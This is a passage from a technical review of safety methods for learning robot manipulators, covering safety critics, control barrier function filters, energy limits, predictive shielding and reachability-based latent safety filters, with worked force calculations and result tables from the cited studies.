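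The critic now has to judge much smaller movements, so its early training includes more examples of small actions. The method also records the part of each movement that the robot completed, not the full movement that the policy requested. Recovery RL instead trains its task policy on the requested action, so the better choice seems to depend on how a method interrupts an action.

The main comparison used a similar simulated maze with a force limit of 30 N. The baseline consulted its critic only when it chose a new movement, as SRL-VIC does. Each training run consisted of 500 trials:

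| Average per training run | Bresa | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Successes, all 12 runs | 81.6 | 10.5 |
| Violations, all 12 runs | 165.6 | 271.1 |
| Successes, best three runs | 236.3 | 30.7 |
| Violations, best three runs | 148.0 | 260.7 |

The faster check reduced violations by 39%, but a third of Bresa's training trials still ended in a violation. The large gap between the average and the best three runs shows that the result depends heavily on the random seed. In a navigation task without a robot arm, Bresa averaged 61.75 successes and 1.08 violations in 120 trials, compared with 12.5 successes and 2.08 violations for the baseline.

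In 200 simulated tests, the policy from the best run succeeded 196 times and committed two violations. After longer training, it was transferred to a real Franka arm, where it completed ten runs without a violation, including runs with added obstacles and runs in which a person pushed the arm with a stick. With only ten runs, the true violation rate could be as high as about 26%, at 95% confidence.

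Capping the spring force (stiffness times distance) at 30 N might have prevented some of the training violations without a critic. A setpoint 30 mm away in each of two perpendicular directions is about 42 mm away diagonally, so at 1,000 N/m the spring pushes with 42 N. Neither SRL-VIC nor Bresa reports a comparison with this cap.

### A critic needs examples of failure

A safety critic can't reliably predict a kind of failure that is missing from its data, so engineers have to cause some violations to prevent others. Bresa's early training data for the maze contained 6,034 violations in 50,000 steps, all simulated. But for the surgical robot in Recovery RL, engineers steered the real tool into obstacles, producing 649 violations in 6,000 steps.

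The surgical robot's obstacles were meant to be hit, but a robot that washes patients can't collect examples of pressing too hard on them. Its developers would have to use a dummy, a simulator or a limit set below the real one, and the warning signs before a violation may then differ from those that occur before the robot presses too hard on a patient.

Force rises faster against a stiffer surface, so warning signs learned on one material may not hold on another. Suppose a critic has learned on foam with a stiffness of 1,000 N/m. When the tool presses with 15 N and moves inward at 0.2 m/s, the force rises at 200 N/s, so the robot has at least 75 milliseconds before it reaches 30 N. On the 10,000 N/m wall, the force rises ten times as fast at the same speed, and the robot has about 8 milliseconds. A critic that receives only the current force and the proposed movement can get identical inputs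 in both cases.

Removing position from the critic's inputs, as SRL-VIC does, may help when the walls have moved, but it does not solve this problem. Recent changes in force would help distinguish the two surfaces if the training data included both.

The early dataset can be small. Thananjeyan and colleagues still obtained good results in the simulated block task with 1,000 recorded steps, about 18 of which would be violations at the original proportion. But the data must cover the ways the task can go wrong, and the engineers may not know all of them. The researchers leave formal guarantees for Recovery RL to future work, and the method limits only an estimated probability of violation. A filter based on a control barrier function can check actions during training with a stronger guarantee, but it needs a model of how commands affect the quantity being limited.

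### Unexpected contact along the arm

The critics in SRL-VIC and Bresa monitor contact at the tool, but a policy can also drive the elbow into something. Zhu and colleagues' 2022 contact-safe framework handles this in the controller, without using examples of failure. It calculates how the arm's momentum should change under the motor torques, and an unexplained difference from the actual change indicates an outside force. The controller subtracts the force measured at the tool, so the remainder should come from contact elsewhere on the arm.

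The Franka arm has seven joints but needs only six to set the tool's position and orientation, so the elbow can move while the tool stays in place. The controller normally uses this extra freedom to hold the arm in a chosen posture. When it detects a collision, it stops the posture control from pushing along the direction of contact, so the arm gives way while the tool continues its task.

The policy learned to wipe a whiteboard in simulation, then ran on the real arm without further training. It set movements and stiffness at 60 Hz, while the controller ran at 1,000 Hz. In normal wiping, the tool's contact force peaked at about 5 N, well below the 40 N limit. The baseline, VICES with added posture control, performed about as well, since the new method changes only what happens when the arm itself is hit.

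The researchers then placed an unfamiliar black block on the board, which caused the policy to swing the arm to the right, and held a plastic bottle in its path. The baseline crushed the bottle, while the new controller applied about a third of the contact force and did not deform it. When a person pushed the arm during wiping, the tool moved less than 1 cm off course, compared with up to 4 cm for the baseline. These demonstrations do not establish how often the controller succeeds.

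The controller also reacts too slowly to reduce the first peak of force in a hard impact. With the reported settings, a sudden, constant disturbance of 10 N·m would take about 110 milliseconds to cross the detection threshold, while the force in the wall example peaked after 22 milliseconds. The controller can still relieve a sustained push against a person or object.

### Training in simulation with a force limit

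Noseworthy, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *FORGE*, use simulation to train assembly policies that receive a force limit as an input, like the policy of He and Deng. The training reward includes the penalty

−β·max(0, |F| − F_th)

where F is the contact force, F_th the limit and β the size of the penalty. The limit varies during training, so an engineer can change it later without retraining the policy.

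The simulator also varies the friction, the mass of the parts and the controller's settings. The policy receives noisy force readings but not the controller's gains, so it must learn from the readings how much force its commands produce. A separate rule limits how far the setpoint can be from the tool. This caps the commanded force at a value between 6.4 and 20 N, depending on the simulated settings.

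Noseworthy and colleagues transferred the policies to a real Franka arm without training them there. One task was to insert an 8 mm peg into a hole 0.5 mm wider, with an error of up to 5 mm in the robot's estimate of the hole's position. Each version of the method had 45 trials:

| Version | Success rate | Mean force | Maximum force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete method | 84% | 5.5 N | 12.8 N |
| No force readings | 82% | 7.1 N | 14.2 N |
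| No variation of the simulated dynamics | 91% | 6.3 N | 13.1 N |
| No force penalty, lower controller gain | 64% | 6.9 N | 11.9 N |

The complete method applied the least force on average. The version without varied dynamics succeeded slightly more often, but the difference is within the uncertainty of 45 trials. The version without a force penalty had the lowest maximum force, perhaps because its lower gain already restricted how hard it could push. The penalty made a clearer difference in the task of threading a nut onto a bolt, where the nut always slipped out of the gripper without it.

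The penalty no longer has any effect on the real robot, so nothing stops the policy if it exceeds the force limit. The cap on the setpoint restricts steady pushes but not the first impact. The policy may also react too late if the real parts are stiffer than the simulated ones.

FORGE can also adjust the force limit through real trials. A snap-fit connector that needs 15 N will not close under a lower limit. The robot starts at 7.5 N and, if an attempt runs out of time, raises the limit and tries again. To detect success, it uses a prediction that the policy learned to make in simulation. But a misaligned connector can also cause an attempt to run out of time, and raising the limit then makes the robot push harder on a jammed part. The engineer needs to set a maximum that protects the part even when the limit is raised for the wrong reason.

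### Human correction on the real robot

A robot may have to learn on real objects when the materials are hard to simulate. In HIL-SERL, a method from 2024, a person watches the trials, takes control when the policy seems about to go wrong, and then hands control back. The algorithm learns from these corrections as well as from the robot's own attempts, and the person should need to intervene less often as the policy improves. Later work applies the same approach to pretrained robot models.

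The supervisor can prevent errors that develop slowly, such as carrying a plug to the wrong socket, but impacts happen too fast. A person takes roughly 200 milliseconds to react, and in that time a tool moving at 0.25 m/s travels 5 cm. In the wall example, the force would peak about 180 milliseconds before the person could respond. Excessive steady force is also hard to notice, because a tool pressing on a rigid surface with 40 N can look the same as one pressing with 10 N. The robot therefore needs a low approach speed and a force limit in its controller, even with a supervisor.

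If the supervisor always intervenes early, a safety critic trained on these trials also has few failures to learn from. Developers could treat each intervention as a warning sign, but the critic would then learn when the supervisor became worried, which may not match when the force was about to exceed its limit. Once the supervisor leaves, the policy may also reach states from which it has never had to recover alone.

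## How do control barrier functions block unsafe commands, and where does contact undermine them?

A supervisor reacts too late to an impact, and a safety critic can miss dangers absent from its data. A control barrier function replaces the critic's learned estimate with a calculation. It uses a model of how commands change the contact force to set a limit on each command that keeps the force within bounds. A safety filter between the policy and the robot changes only the commands that would exceed this limit. The guarantee depends on the accuracy of the force model, and contact is hard to model.

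### From a safe set to an allowed command

The engineer first writes a function h(x) of the robot's state x that is zero or positive when the state is safe. In the wall example, x is the depth to which the tool has dented the wall, and the force F = kx must stay below 30 N, so

h(x) = 30 − kx

A filter could keep h above zero by forbidding any decrease, but then the robot could never press harder than it already does. The barrier condition instead lets h fall, but more slowly the closer it gets to zero:

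ḣ ≥ −α·h

Here ḣ is the rate of change of h, and α is a positive number the engineer chooses. If the condition holds at every moment, h(t) is at least h(0)·e^(−αt), which never reaches zero.

Suppose the policy commands a velocity u into the wall. The force then rises at a rate of ku, so ḣ = −ku, and the condition becomes

u ≤ α(30 − F)/k

With α = 10 per second and k = 10,000 N/m, the tool may advance at up to 30 mm/s at first touch, 10 mm/s at 20 N and 1 mm/s at 29 N. If a disturbance pushes the force up to 32 N, the tool must retreat at 2 mm/s or faster.

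A robot has many possible commands, so the filter looks for the allowed one nearest to what the policy requested:

minimise ‖u − u_policy‖² subject to ∇h(x)·(f(x) + g(x)u) ≥ −α·h(x)

The function f describes how the state changes without a command, and g describes what the command adds. The filter solves a quadratic program, which computers can do quickly because the objective is a squared distance and the constraint is linear in u. With a single constraint, a formula gives the answer directly. Suppose the tool is pressing on the wall with 20 N, and the policy commands it to move at 40 mm/s along the wall and 30 mm/s into it. The filter reduces the inward speed to 10 mm/s and leaves the speed along the wall unchanged.

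The calculation uses only the policy's output, so it works equally well for a learned policy that nobody can inspect. AEGIS, a safety layer for pretrained robot models, relies on the same idea.

### Velocity commands and torque commands

The basic barrier condition works only for limits of relative degree one, meaning that the command directly affects ḣ. A force limit meets this requirement when the robot takes velocity commands, which directly set how fast the force changes. With torque commands, the limit has relative degree two because ḣ = −kv depends on the present velocity v, which no choice of torque can change at that moment.

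The usual remedy is to apply the condition twice. The engineer defines a second function,

h₂ = ḣ + αh = α(30 − F) − kv

which is positive when the tool is moving more slowly than the velocity filter would allow. Requiring ḣ₂ ≥ −α₂h₂ then gives a limit on the acceleration a:

a ≤ α·α₂(30 − F)/k − (α + α₂)v

If both rates are 10 per second and the tool is moving into the wall at 10 mm/s while pressing on it with 20 N, the tool must decelerate at 0.1 m/s² or more. The wall pushes back with 20 N, so the motors may push the 2 kg tool forward with at most 19.8 N.

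The guarantee holds only if h and h₂ are both non-negative at the start. In an earlier example, the tool was pressing with 20 N and still moving inward at 0.2 m/s, twenty times the permitted speed. The formula then requires a deceleration of only 3.9 m/s², but stopping in the remaining millimetre takes an average of 20 m/s². A filter switched on at that point would let the tool exceed the limit.

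Many researchers avoid relative degree two by filtering velocity commands, which a fast inner controller then tracks. *Grasp Execution Without a Planner* (2026) states that, for this to work, the inner controller must reduce its velocity error exponentially and the filter must shrink the safe set to allow for the remaining error. *Safe Physical Interaction of All-Electric Heavy-Duty Robotic Manipulators via Control Barrier Functions* (2026) adds a similar margin for large electric arms. If the inner controller in the wall example could exceed the commanded speed by 2 mm/s, the filter would have to reduce the permitted speed at 20 N from 10 to 8 mm/s.

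Morton and Pavone (2025), in *Safe, Task-Consistent Manipulation with Operational Space Control Barrier Functions*, object that this assumption fails in fast movements and cannot be used with compliant control. The second point matters most for contact, because a compliant controller is supposed to deviate from its command when something pushes back. Lawan, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety-Critical Adaptive Impedance Control via Nonsmooth Control Barrier Functions*, offer a barrier for impedance control that combines each joint's position and velocity limits in one function of relative degree one, so the filter can act on torques directly. They prove that the joints stay within these limits and simulate a seven-joint arm under external forces, but the barrier does not limit the contact force.

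### Errors in stiffness and timing

Suppose the wall's true stiffness is 40,000 N/m, but the filter still uses 10,000 N/m. The result depends on where the filter gets its value for the force and how often it updates the command:

| Source of the force value | Update rate | Result if the robot always moves at the permitted speed |
|---|---|---|
| Force sensor | 1,000 Hz | The force approaches 30 N from below |
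| Force sensor | 20 Hz | The force jumps from 20 N to 40 N in one step |
| Depth multiplied by 10,000 N/m | Any | The force can reach 120 N |

In the first two cases, the filter permits 10 mm/s at 20 N. At 1,000 Hz, the tool moves 0.01 mm before the next reading, which adds 0.4 N. At 20 Hz, it moves 0.5 mm, which adds 20 N. The filter then commands a retreat at 10 mm/s, the force drops back to 20 N, and the cycle repeats. At first touch, the filter permits 30 mm/s, so at 20 Hz the force would jump to 60 N by the next reading.

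For a velocity-controlled tool with an accurate sensor, the force stays below the limit if

α·Δt·(k_true/k_model) ≤ 1

where Δt is the time between updates. In the example, the filter must update at least 40 times a second. It therefore belongs in the fast controller, not in a policy that runs at 20 Hz.

A higher update rate does not help in the third case, because the filter calculates a force of 30 N at a depth of 3 mm, where the true force is 120 N. The engineer could set the filter for the highest plausible stiffness, but a filter set for 40,000 N/m stops the tool at 0.75 mm. At that depth the force on the original wall is only 7.5 N, which may be too little for the task.

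Dickson, Pacheco Garcia and colleagues tested this kind of filter on a physical soft pneumatic arm in *Safe Autonomous Environmental Contact for Soft Robots using Control Barrier Functions* (2025). They assumed that the surface's position and stiffness were known, converted the force limit into a maximum depth, and used a barrier to keep the arm's tip within that depth. They then commanded a fixed sequence of pressures that would push the tip into a flexible plate. Without the filter, the force peaked about 21% above the limit. With two of the filter's settings, it peaked 9% and 17% below the limit. The most cautious setting stopped the arm before it touched the plate.

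In other tests by Dickson and colleagues, the arm exceeded the limit under very permissive settings, both in simulation and on hardware. They attribute this mainly to the time between updates, as in the 20 Hz example. They also often observed oscillations. The filter covered only the tip, so it did not limit contact when another part of the arm touched the plate, as happened in some tests.

### The moment of first touch

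Before contact, the force is zero at any speed, so a barrier on measured force does not limit approach speed. When the tool touches the wall, the permitted speed drops immediately to 30 mm/s. A 2 kg tool arriving at 250 mm/s cannot slow down that quickly, so the force peaks at about 35 N, as it did without the filter.

The engineer can extend the barrier into free space by adding the remaining distance to the wall. The permitted speed is then α times the sum of that distance and the 3 mm by which the tool may dent the wall. It falls from 230 mm/s at a distance of 20 mm to 80 mm/s at 5 mm and 30 mm/s at first touch. However, this relies on an accurate estimate of the wall's position. If the wall is 5 mm closer than the camera indicates, the tool may arrive at 80 mm/s, and a filter without a force sensor would allow it to press 8 mm into the wall with a force of 80 N. It is safer to use the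 distance during the approach and the measured force after contact.

Zhang and colleagues consider filters especially useful near changes of contact mode, such as from free motion to contact or from contact to sliding. The force model also changes most abruptly at these moments. Kim and colleagues say that force barriers give conditional guarantees, and that their effectiveness is often limited because contact is hard to model.

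### Smoothing the contact model

Some simulators make the change at first touch gradual. In an ideal model of rigid contact, either the gap between two objects or the force between them is zero, so their product is always zero. A smoothed model sets the product to a small positive number instead:

force × gap = κ

With κ = 0.0001 N·m, the objects already repel each other with 0.1 N when they are 1 mm apart, and 0.25 N at 0.4 mm. The force now varies smoothly with the gap, so a program can calculate how a small change in the command would affect the force.

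Lee, Kim and Sloth (2026), in *Safety-Critical Control for Smoothed Implicit Contact Dynamics*, built a barrier filter on such a model. The simulator has no simple formula for the force that a command will produce. It has to solve a set of equations at every time step. The filter solves them for the requested command, then estimates the force for nearby commands with a straight-line approximation. The barrier condition applies to this estimate:

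ĥ_next ≥ (1 − α)·h_now

where h is the force limit minus the force, ĥ is its estimated value, and α is now a fraction between 0 and 1. Lee and colleagues used 0.95, which lets the robot use up 95% of the remaining margin in one step.

A smaller κ brings the model closer to ideal contact and, in a test with a box on a flat surface, also made the straight-line estimate more accurate. But it did not always make the robot safer. Of four values tested with a force limit of 0.25 N, only κ = 0.0001, which was neither the smallest nor the largest, kept the force within the limit. In a separate comparison of 20 values for the box, by contrast, violations occurred only in an intermediate range. For a hopping robot, the safety margin grew steadily with κ.

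Changing κ affects the robot's movements as well as the model's accuracy. Halving κ halves the force if the gap stays the same. But the filter may then let the robot move closer, and if the gap shrinks to a third of its original size, the force ends up 50% higher than it was before κ changed.

Lee and colleagues therefore choose κ for each task by simulating many short movements near the force limit. They also record how far the estimate falls below the simulated force and add a fixed margin δ to the condition:

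ĥ_next ≥ (1 − α)·h_now + δ

If the estimate is never too low by more than δ, the force in the smoothed model provably stays within the limit. They tested the filter on four simulated systems:

| System | Peak force without filter | With plain filter | With added margin | Violation rate, plain filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Box on a surface | 121% of limit | 100.1% | 99.9% | 35% |
| Pushing an object | 133% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 26% |
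| Pivoting a box | 121% | 100.3% | 98.3% | 5% |
| Hopping robot | 108% | 100.9% | 94.0% | 3% |

The margin eliminated all violations, but the plain filter had already kept them to less than 1% above the limit. In the pushing task, violations occurred 26% of the time with the plain filter but were too small to show in the reported figures. The margin had a more practical benefit in the box-pivoting and hopping tasks, which failed with the plain filter but succeeded with the margin. Without any filter, the pivoting task also succeeded, but the hopping task failed.

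The proof depends on δ, which Lee and colleagues take from a sample of simulated movements, so an unfamiliar situation could produce an error larger than δ. The proof also applies only to smoothed contact. To cover the difference from unsmoothed contact, they derive a further margin equal to the effective mass times the range of possible speeds after contact, divided by the time step. For a 2 kg tool, a range of 0.25 m/s and a time step of 10 milliseconds, the margin is 50 N, which would rule out every command if the force limit were 30 N. Lee and colleagues did not calculate or test this margin for their own systems or run the filter on a real robot.

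### Limiting energy instead of force

*ContactRL* (Mulkana, Yu and colleagues, 2025) avoids modelling contact by limiting the tool's kinetic energy. The robot, a UR3e arm with a gripper, picks small objects such as screws from a person's open palm. The researchers trained its policy in simulation with a reward for gentle contact and a penalty for forces above 50 N. The policy succeeded in about 87% of simulated trials and exceeded 50 N in 0.2%. A policy rewarded only for reaching the object exceeded 50 N in 52%.

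During use, a filter enforces the condition

½mv² ≤ 0.30 J

With the paper's value of 0.93 kg for the mass m, the energy limit caps the speed at about 0.80 m/s. If the policy commands a higher speed, the filter scales it down without changing the direction. Mulkana and colleagues claim that this guarantees a contact force below 50 N. They argue that force is the rate at which momentum changes, so limiting the energy limits the force.

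But the rate also depends on how long the tool takes to stop. At 0.80 m/s, the tool has a momentum of about 0.75 N·s. Stopping it in 15 milliseconds takes an average force of 50 N, and stopping it in 3 milliseconds takes about 250 N. The stiffness of the contact determines the stopping time. For a spring-like surface that cannot move, the peak force is √(2Ek), where E is the energy:

| Contact stiffness | Peak force at 0.30 J | Energy that produces 50 N |
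|---|---|---|
| 1,000 N/m | 24 N | 1.25 J |
| 4,170 N/m | 50 N | 0.30 J |
| 10,000 N/m | 77 N | 0.125 J |
| 75,000 N/m | 212 N | 0.017 J |

The last row uses the stiffness that ISO/TS 15066 assigns to the hand. Even if the hand is free to recoil and has an effective mass of 0.6 kg, the peak force is about 133 N. That is below the specification's 280 N limit for momentary contact but well above the 50 N limit that the filter is supposed to guarantee. The filter also underestimates the tool's energy if the arm's effective mass is greater than 0.93 kg.

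Like an energy tank, a limit on kinetic energy does not restrict a steady push, because a motionless tool has no kinetic energy. With a controller stiffness of 20,000 N/m, a setpoint 10 mm behind the surface of the example wall produces 67 N at rest, however slowly the robot moves the setpoint there. Mulkana and colleagues say that their safety limits do not depend on the stiffness of the person's hand. This is true of the energy limit, but the contact force does depend on that stiffness.

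The hardware results were much better than one might expect from these calculations. In 360 handovers with 12 people, the measured force stayed below 10 N, and 95% of the peaks were below 7 N. This is good evidence that the complete system was gentle in this task, but it does not confirm the 50 N guarantee, because the force never came close enough to the limit to test whether the filter would enforce it. The participants also had instructions to be cautious, and some moved their hands to help the robot reach the object.

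### Filters for fingers and for the whole arm

A force barrier is easier to build when the contact mode does not change. In *Learning Stable In-Grasp Manipulation in a Non-Dropping Action Space*, Doan, Arita and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated hand to move and turn an object without releasing it. Each finger must press hard enough to hold the object but not hard enough to damage it, which gives two barriers:

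F − F_min ≥ 0 and F_max − F ≥ 0

The policy chooses how hard each finger pushes to move the object, and the filter adjusts these forces before the commands reach the motors. The filter predicts the fingertip forces from the motor torques with a static model, which assumes that the fingers barely accelerate. Under this assumption, a change in torque changes the force immediately, which avoids the problem of relative degree two. The filter uses stricter force limits to allow for errors in the model.

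The hand never dropped an object during training, even though the reward did not penalize drops. When the researchers replaced the filter with a penalty, the policy dropped objects and also learned to release and catch them, which earned reward until a catch failed. In an object-turning task, a standard method without the filter or the underlying grasp controller dropped objects 3,138 times. This comparison does not isolate the filter's contribution, because the controller already produces a stable grasp. The results also cover only drops, not how often a finger exceeded its force limits.

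Morton and Pavone's filter covers the whole arm and is designed to preserve the tool's acceleration and the arm's preferred posture. The simplest objective, staying close to the requested torques, can disturb the tool's motion more than necessary. In simulation, a Franka arm satisfied 168 constraints at once, including joint limits, collision avoidance and workspace limits. The filter ran at almost 1,900 Hz even with the arm's full dynamics included.

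Morton and Pavone also give a formula for limiting the contact wrench, but they did not test it. The formula limits the force that the motors apply at the tool, which equals the contact force only when the tool is at rest. In the earlier example, the tool was moving inward at 0.2 m/s with its motors off, so the limit would have been satisfied while the contact force rose to 35 N.

### When no command satisfies every limit

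The quadratic program has no solution when no command satisfies every barrier. For example, a tool pressing with 40 N might have to retreat at 10 mm/s or faster to satisfy the force barrier, while the barrier for a shelf behind the elbow limits its retreat to 4 mm/s.

Morton and Pavone handle this with slack variables, which measure how far a command falls short of each condition. The program can allow a shortfall but incurs a large penalty for it, so the relative sizes of the penalties determine which condition is relaxed. If the force limit has a much higher penalty, the tool retreats at 10 mm/s and the elbow approaches the shelf faster than its barrier permits. This need not cause a collision, because the elbow may still have room to stop. Morton and Pavone acknowledge that a relaxed program usually keeps the robot safe but no longer guarantees safety.

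Motor limits can conflict with a barrier in the same way, for example when a filter requires more braking than the motors can provide. Lawan and colleagues relax the torque limits with an exact penalty, which is large enough that the program still finds a command within the limits whenever one exists. Doan and colleagues' filter can always fall back on setting the forces that move the object to zero, so that the hand just holds it still. Their program also includes a slack variable, so it always returns an answer, though that answer may not meet both force limits.

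### Safe but stuck

Even when the limits are all compatible, a filter can stop the robot from finishing its task. Suppose a peg rests on the rim of a hole and the policy keeps pushing it straight down. The filter holds the force at or below 30 N, but the peg never enters the hole. Control engineers call this kind of resting point an unwanted equilibrium.

Chen, Mestres and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Policy Optimization via Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters*, point out that a filter can create these resting points even if the original controller would always reach its goal. It can also make the robot circle endlessly or move ever further away. Some unwanted resting points are unavoidable. With an obstacle in the middle of the safe region, the best possible outcome is a single unstable resting point, from which a small disturbance will free the robot.

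Chen and colleagues reduce the problem by tuning the controller and the filter together. Their algorithm simulates the filtered system from many starting points and adjusts the controller's gains, the rate α and the weights in the quadratic program. It penalises movements that end far from the goal and tries only controllers that would be stable without the filter. The method eliminated some resting points that had trapped the system in numerical experiments on obstacle avoidance. It applies only to linear systems with linear controllers, so it does not yet cover a neural policy or a peg on a rim. For the peg, the policy also needs to detect that it has stopped making progress and try a sideways movement.

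### Training with the filter on

A filter can also protect the robot while the policy is still learning, but the policy may become dependent on it. If the filter corrects every dangerous command, the training data never includes the consequences, so the policy isn't trained to stop issuing such commands.

Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025), in *CBF-RL*, measured this effect in a simulated navigation task. The robot carried out the filtered velocity at each step. In one version of the training, the reward also penalised the policy for requesting a velocity that broke the barrier condition or differed from the filtered one. The researchers then tested the policies in 1,000 random environments, with and without the filter:

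| Training method | Success with filter | Success without filter |
|---|---|---|
| Filter and safety reward | 99.0% | 92.7% |
| Filter only | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| Safety reward only | Not tested | 91.9% |
| Neither | Not tested | 51.4% |

The policy trained with only the filter performed worse without it than a policy with no safety training. The safety reward removed most of this dependence on the filter. Adding the filter to the safety reward improved final success by less than one percentage point, which is within the uncertainty of 1,000 tests. The filter more clearly sped up learning and reduced violations during training. With random disturbances added to the robot's movement, the difference in success grew to about four percentage points.

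Yang and colleagues also prove that, in a simulator that advances in small enough steps, the barrier condition keeps the robot within the safe set, apart from an error that shrinks with the step size. The proof assumes that the robot moves exactly as commanded and requires α·Δt to be greater than 0 and at most 1. The 20 Hz wall example exceeds this limit because the stiffness error multiplies the effective α by four, which raises α·Δt to 2.

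Policies from the combined training then let a real Unitree G1 humanoid avoid obstacles and climb stairs without the filter. Yang and colleagues consider running without the filter an advantage because noisy sensors can make a filter unreliable on hardware. But removing the filter removes the guarantee, and in the navigation task it raised the failure rate from 1% to about 7%. The experiments did not include manipulation or a force limit. For a robot that presses on parts or people, the safer choice is to train with both the filter and the reward, then leave the filter on.

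## Can a robot foresee an unsafe contact and avoid it?

A barrier on measured force takes effect only once the robot makes contact. To soften the impact, the robot has to brake before then, and how early depends on its speed, its motors and the wall. Reachability analysis determines how early by finding the states from which the robot can no longer avoid failure. A filter can then intervene just before the robot enters one.

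### The last chance to brake

In the wall example, the tool must touch the wall at no more than about 0.21 m/s to keep the force below 30 N. Suppose the motors can slow it by at most 2 m/s². Full braking over a distance s reduces the square of the speed by 4s, so the highest safe speed at that distance is

v_max = √(0.21² + 4s)

At 2 cm this gives about 0.35 m/s. The table shows what happens if the robot starts braking fully at that distance:

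| Speed 2 cm from the wall | Speed at first touch | Peak force | Smallest margin below 30 N |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 m/s | Stops before the wall | 0 N | 30 N |
| 0.30 m/s | 0.10 m/s | 14 N | 16 N |
| 0.35 m/s | 0.21 m/s | 29 N | 1 N |
| 0.40 m/s | 0.28 m/s | 40 N | −10 N |

A monitor that checks the current force would accept all four speeds, because the tool is not yet touching anything. At 0.40 m/s, however, no command can prevent the violation. The table assumes that the motors stop braking at first touch, but braking through the impact would lower the last peak only to about 36 N.

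The failure set contains the states in which the force already exceeds the limit. The unsafe set is larger because it also contains states such as the one in the last row, where failure has become inevitable. The distance-based barrier in the previous section was stricter than necessary, allowing only 0.23 m/s at 2 cm, because it did not account for the motors' braking power.

### Keeping a safe fallback

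A robot can avoid the unsafe set without calculating all of it. Before each command, it can check whether a safe way out would remain afterwards. *A predictive safety filter for learning-based control of constrained nonlinear dynamical systems* (2018) turns this check into an optimisation problem:

minimise ‖u_policy − u₀‖ subject to x_{i+1} = f(x_i, u_i), every x_i and u_i within its limits, and x_N in a terminal safe set

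The filter looks for a plan of N commands, u₀ to u_{N−1}, whose first command is as close as possible to what the policy requested. The model f predicts the resulting states, x₁ to x_N. The terminal safe set contains states in which a known backup controller can keep the robot safe indefinitely, such as standing still in free space. At each step, the filter does the following:

1. It searches for such a plan and, if it finds one, sends the first command to the robot.
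2. If it finds none, it searches for a shorter plan that ends when the last successful plan would have ended. If the model is exact, the rest of that earlier plan is still available.
3. Once the time covered by the earlier plan has run out, the backup controller takes over.

Model predictive shielding replaces the optimisation with a yes-or-no test. The robot simulates the policy's proposed command, then simulates a fixed fallback, such as full braking, from the predicted state. If the fallback avoids failure and ends in the terminal safe set, the robot carries out the proposed command. Otherwise it uses the fallback immediately.

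Suppose the tool is 4 cm from the wall and moving at 0.40 m/s, and the policy commands that same speed for the next 50 milliseconds. This would leave the tool 2 cm from the wall, still at 0.40 m/s, which is the hopeless case in the table. A shield rejects the command and brakes at the full 2 m/s². A predictive filter that accepts every state on the safe side of the boundary needs to brake at only about 0.8 m/s² for now.

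In both methods, the robot starts with a safe fallback and accepts a command only if it will still have one afterwards, so it always has one to use. Braking works as a fallback before contact, but a robot that froze while pressing on a patient's arm would keep pressing, so the engineer may need a different fallback for each phase of a task.

A predictive filter can fail if its model is inaccurate. Wabersich and Zeilinger (2021), in *Predictive control barrier functions*, warn that even minor deviations can cause this. They add a second optimisation problem with softened limits, which always has a solution and steers the system back to states where the original filter works. They demonstrate the method in numerical examples.

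### The Hamilton-Jacobi safety value

Hamilton-Jacobi reachability calculates the whole unsafe set in advance. It starts from a margin function ℓ(s), which is negative when the state s is a failure. In the wall example, ℓ is 30 N minus the present force. The safety value V then satisfies

V(s) = min{ℓ(s), max_a V(f(s, a))}

where f(s, a) is the state that follows action a. V is the smallest margin the robot will ever have if it acts as safely as possible from now on. The last column of the table therefore gives V for each speed. At 0.40 m/s, ℓ is still 30 N but V is −10 N. The equation also gives a fallback policy, which always chooses the action with the highest V.

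V is the margin if the robot takes the safest possible actions, whereas a safety critic estimates a probability under a particular policy.

The exact calculation stores V on a grid of states. The wall example needs only distance and speed, so 100 values of each give 10,000 points. An arm with seven joints has seven positions and seven speeds, so the same resolution would take 10²⁸ points. Adding a soft bag with loose sweets inside would require many more variables, and nobody has a good equation for how the bag and sweets move. Neural networks can approximate V in such cases, but without the formal guarantee.

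### Learning the safety value from images

Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, replace the missing equations with a world model, a network that predicts how observations will change after an action. Their latent safety filter works as follows:

1. Engineers record the robot's camera images and actions, including some failures.
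2. They train the world model. An encoder compresses the images into a list of numbers called a latent state, and a second network predicts the next latent state from the current one and an action.
3. People label the images that show a failure, and a classifier learns to recognise failures from the latent state. Its output serves as ℓ.
4. A reinforcement learning algorithm learns V and the fallback policy using only the world model's predictions, so the robot causes no further real failures at this stage.
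5. In use, the filter predicts the latent state that would follow the policy's proposed action. If V is above a small threshold there, the robot carries out the action. Otherwise the fallback policy takes over.

The researchers first tested the method on a simulated car avoiding an obstacle, for which they could calculate V exactly. Out of 250 starting points from which the car could stay safe, the image-based filter kept it safe in 240 cases, compared with 246 for a filter that received the true state.

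In a second simulation, a robot had to lift a green block from between two red ones. It could touch, push and tilt the red blocks but not topple them. In one recorded failure, the classifier recognised the fallen blocks at step 28, while V showed that they would fall at step 14. The researchers then compared filters on 50 starting positions:

| Filter | Lifted safely | Toppled a block | Did not finish |
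|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64% | 36% | 0% |
| Safety critic, looser threshold | 68% | 28% | 4% |
| Safety critic, stricter threshold | 8% | 22% | 70% |
| Latent safety filter | 80% | 20% | 0% |

The safety critic used the same world model, so the comparison suggests that learning V works better than learning the chance of a violation. However, one in five trials with the latent filter failed.

#### The bag-spilling experiments

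In the hardware tests, a Franka arm had to pick up an open bag of Skittles without spilling any. The training data consisted of 1,300 recordings: 1,000 of random actions, 150 of lifts without a spill and 150 of lifts with one. The researchers labelled the spills by hand.

The experiment tested the filter on two policies trained by imitation. The weaker policy learned from people lifting the bag by its closed end while a hidden seal kept the sweets inside, so its training data didn't show sweets falling out. The stronger one learned from careful lifts by the middle of the bag. Each policy made 15 successful grasps with the filter and 15 without.

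The filter reduced the number of trials in which the weaker policy spilled sweets from 11 (73.4%) to four (26.4%). Three of those four spills involved a single sweet, whereas the unfiltered policy often lost about 85% of the bag. The stronger policy spilled one sweet in 15 trials with or without the filter.

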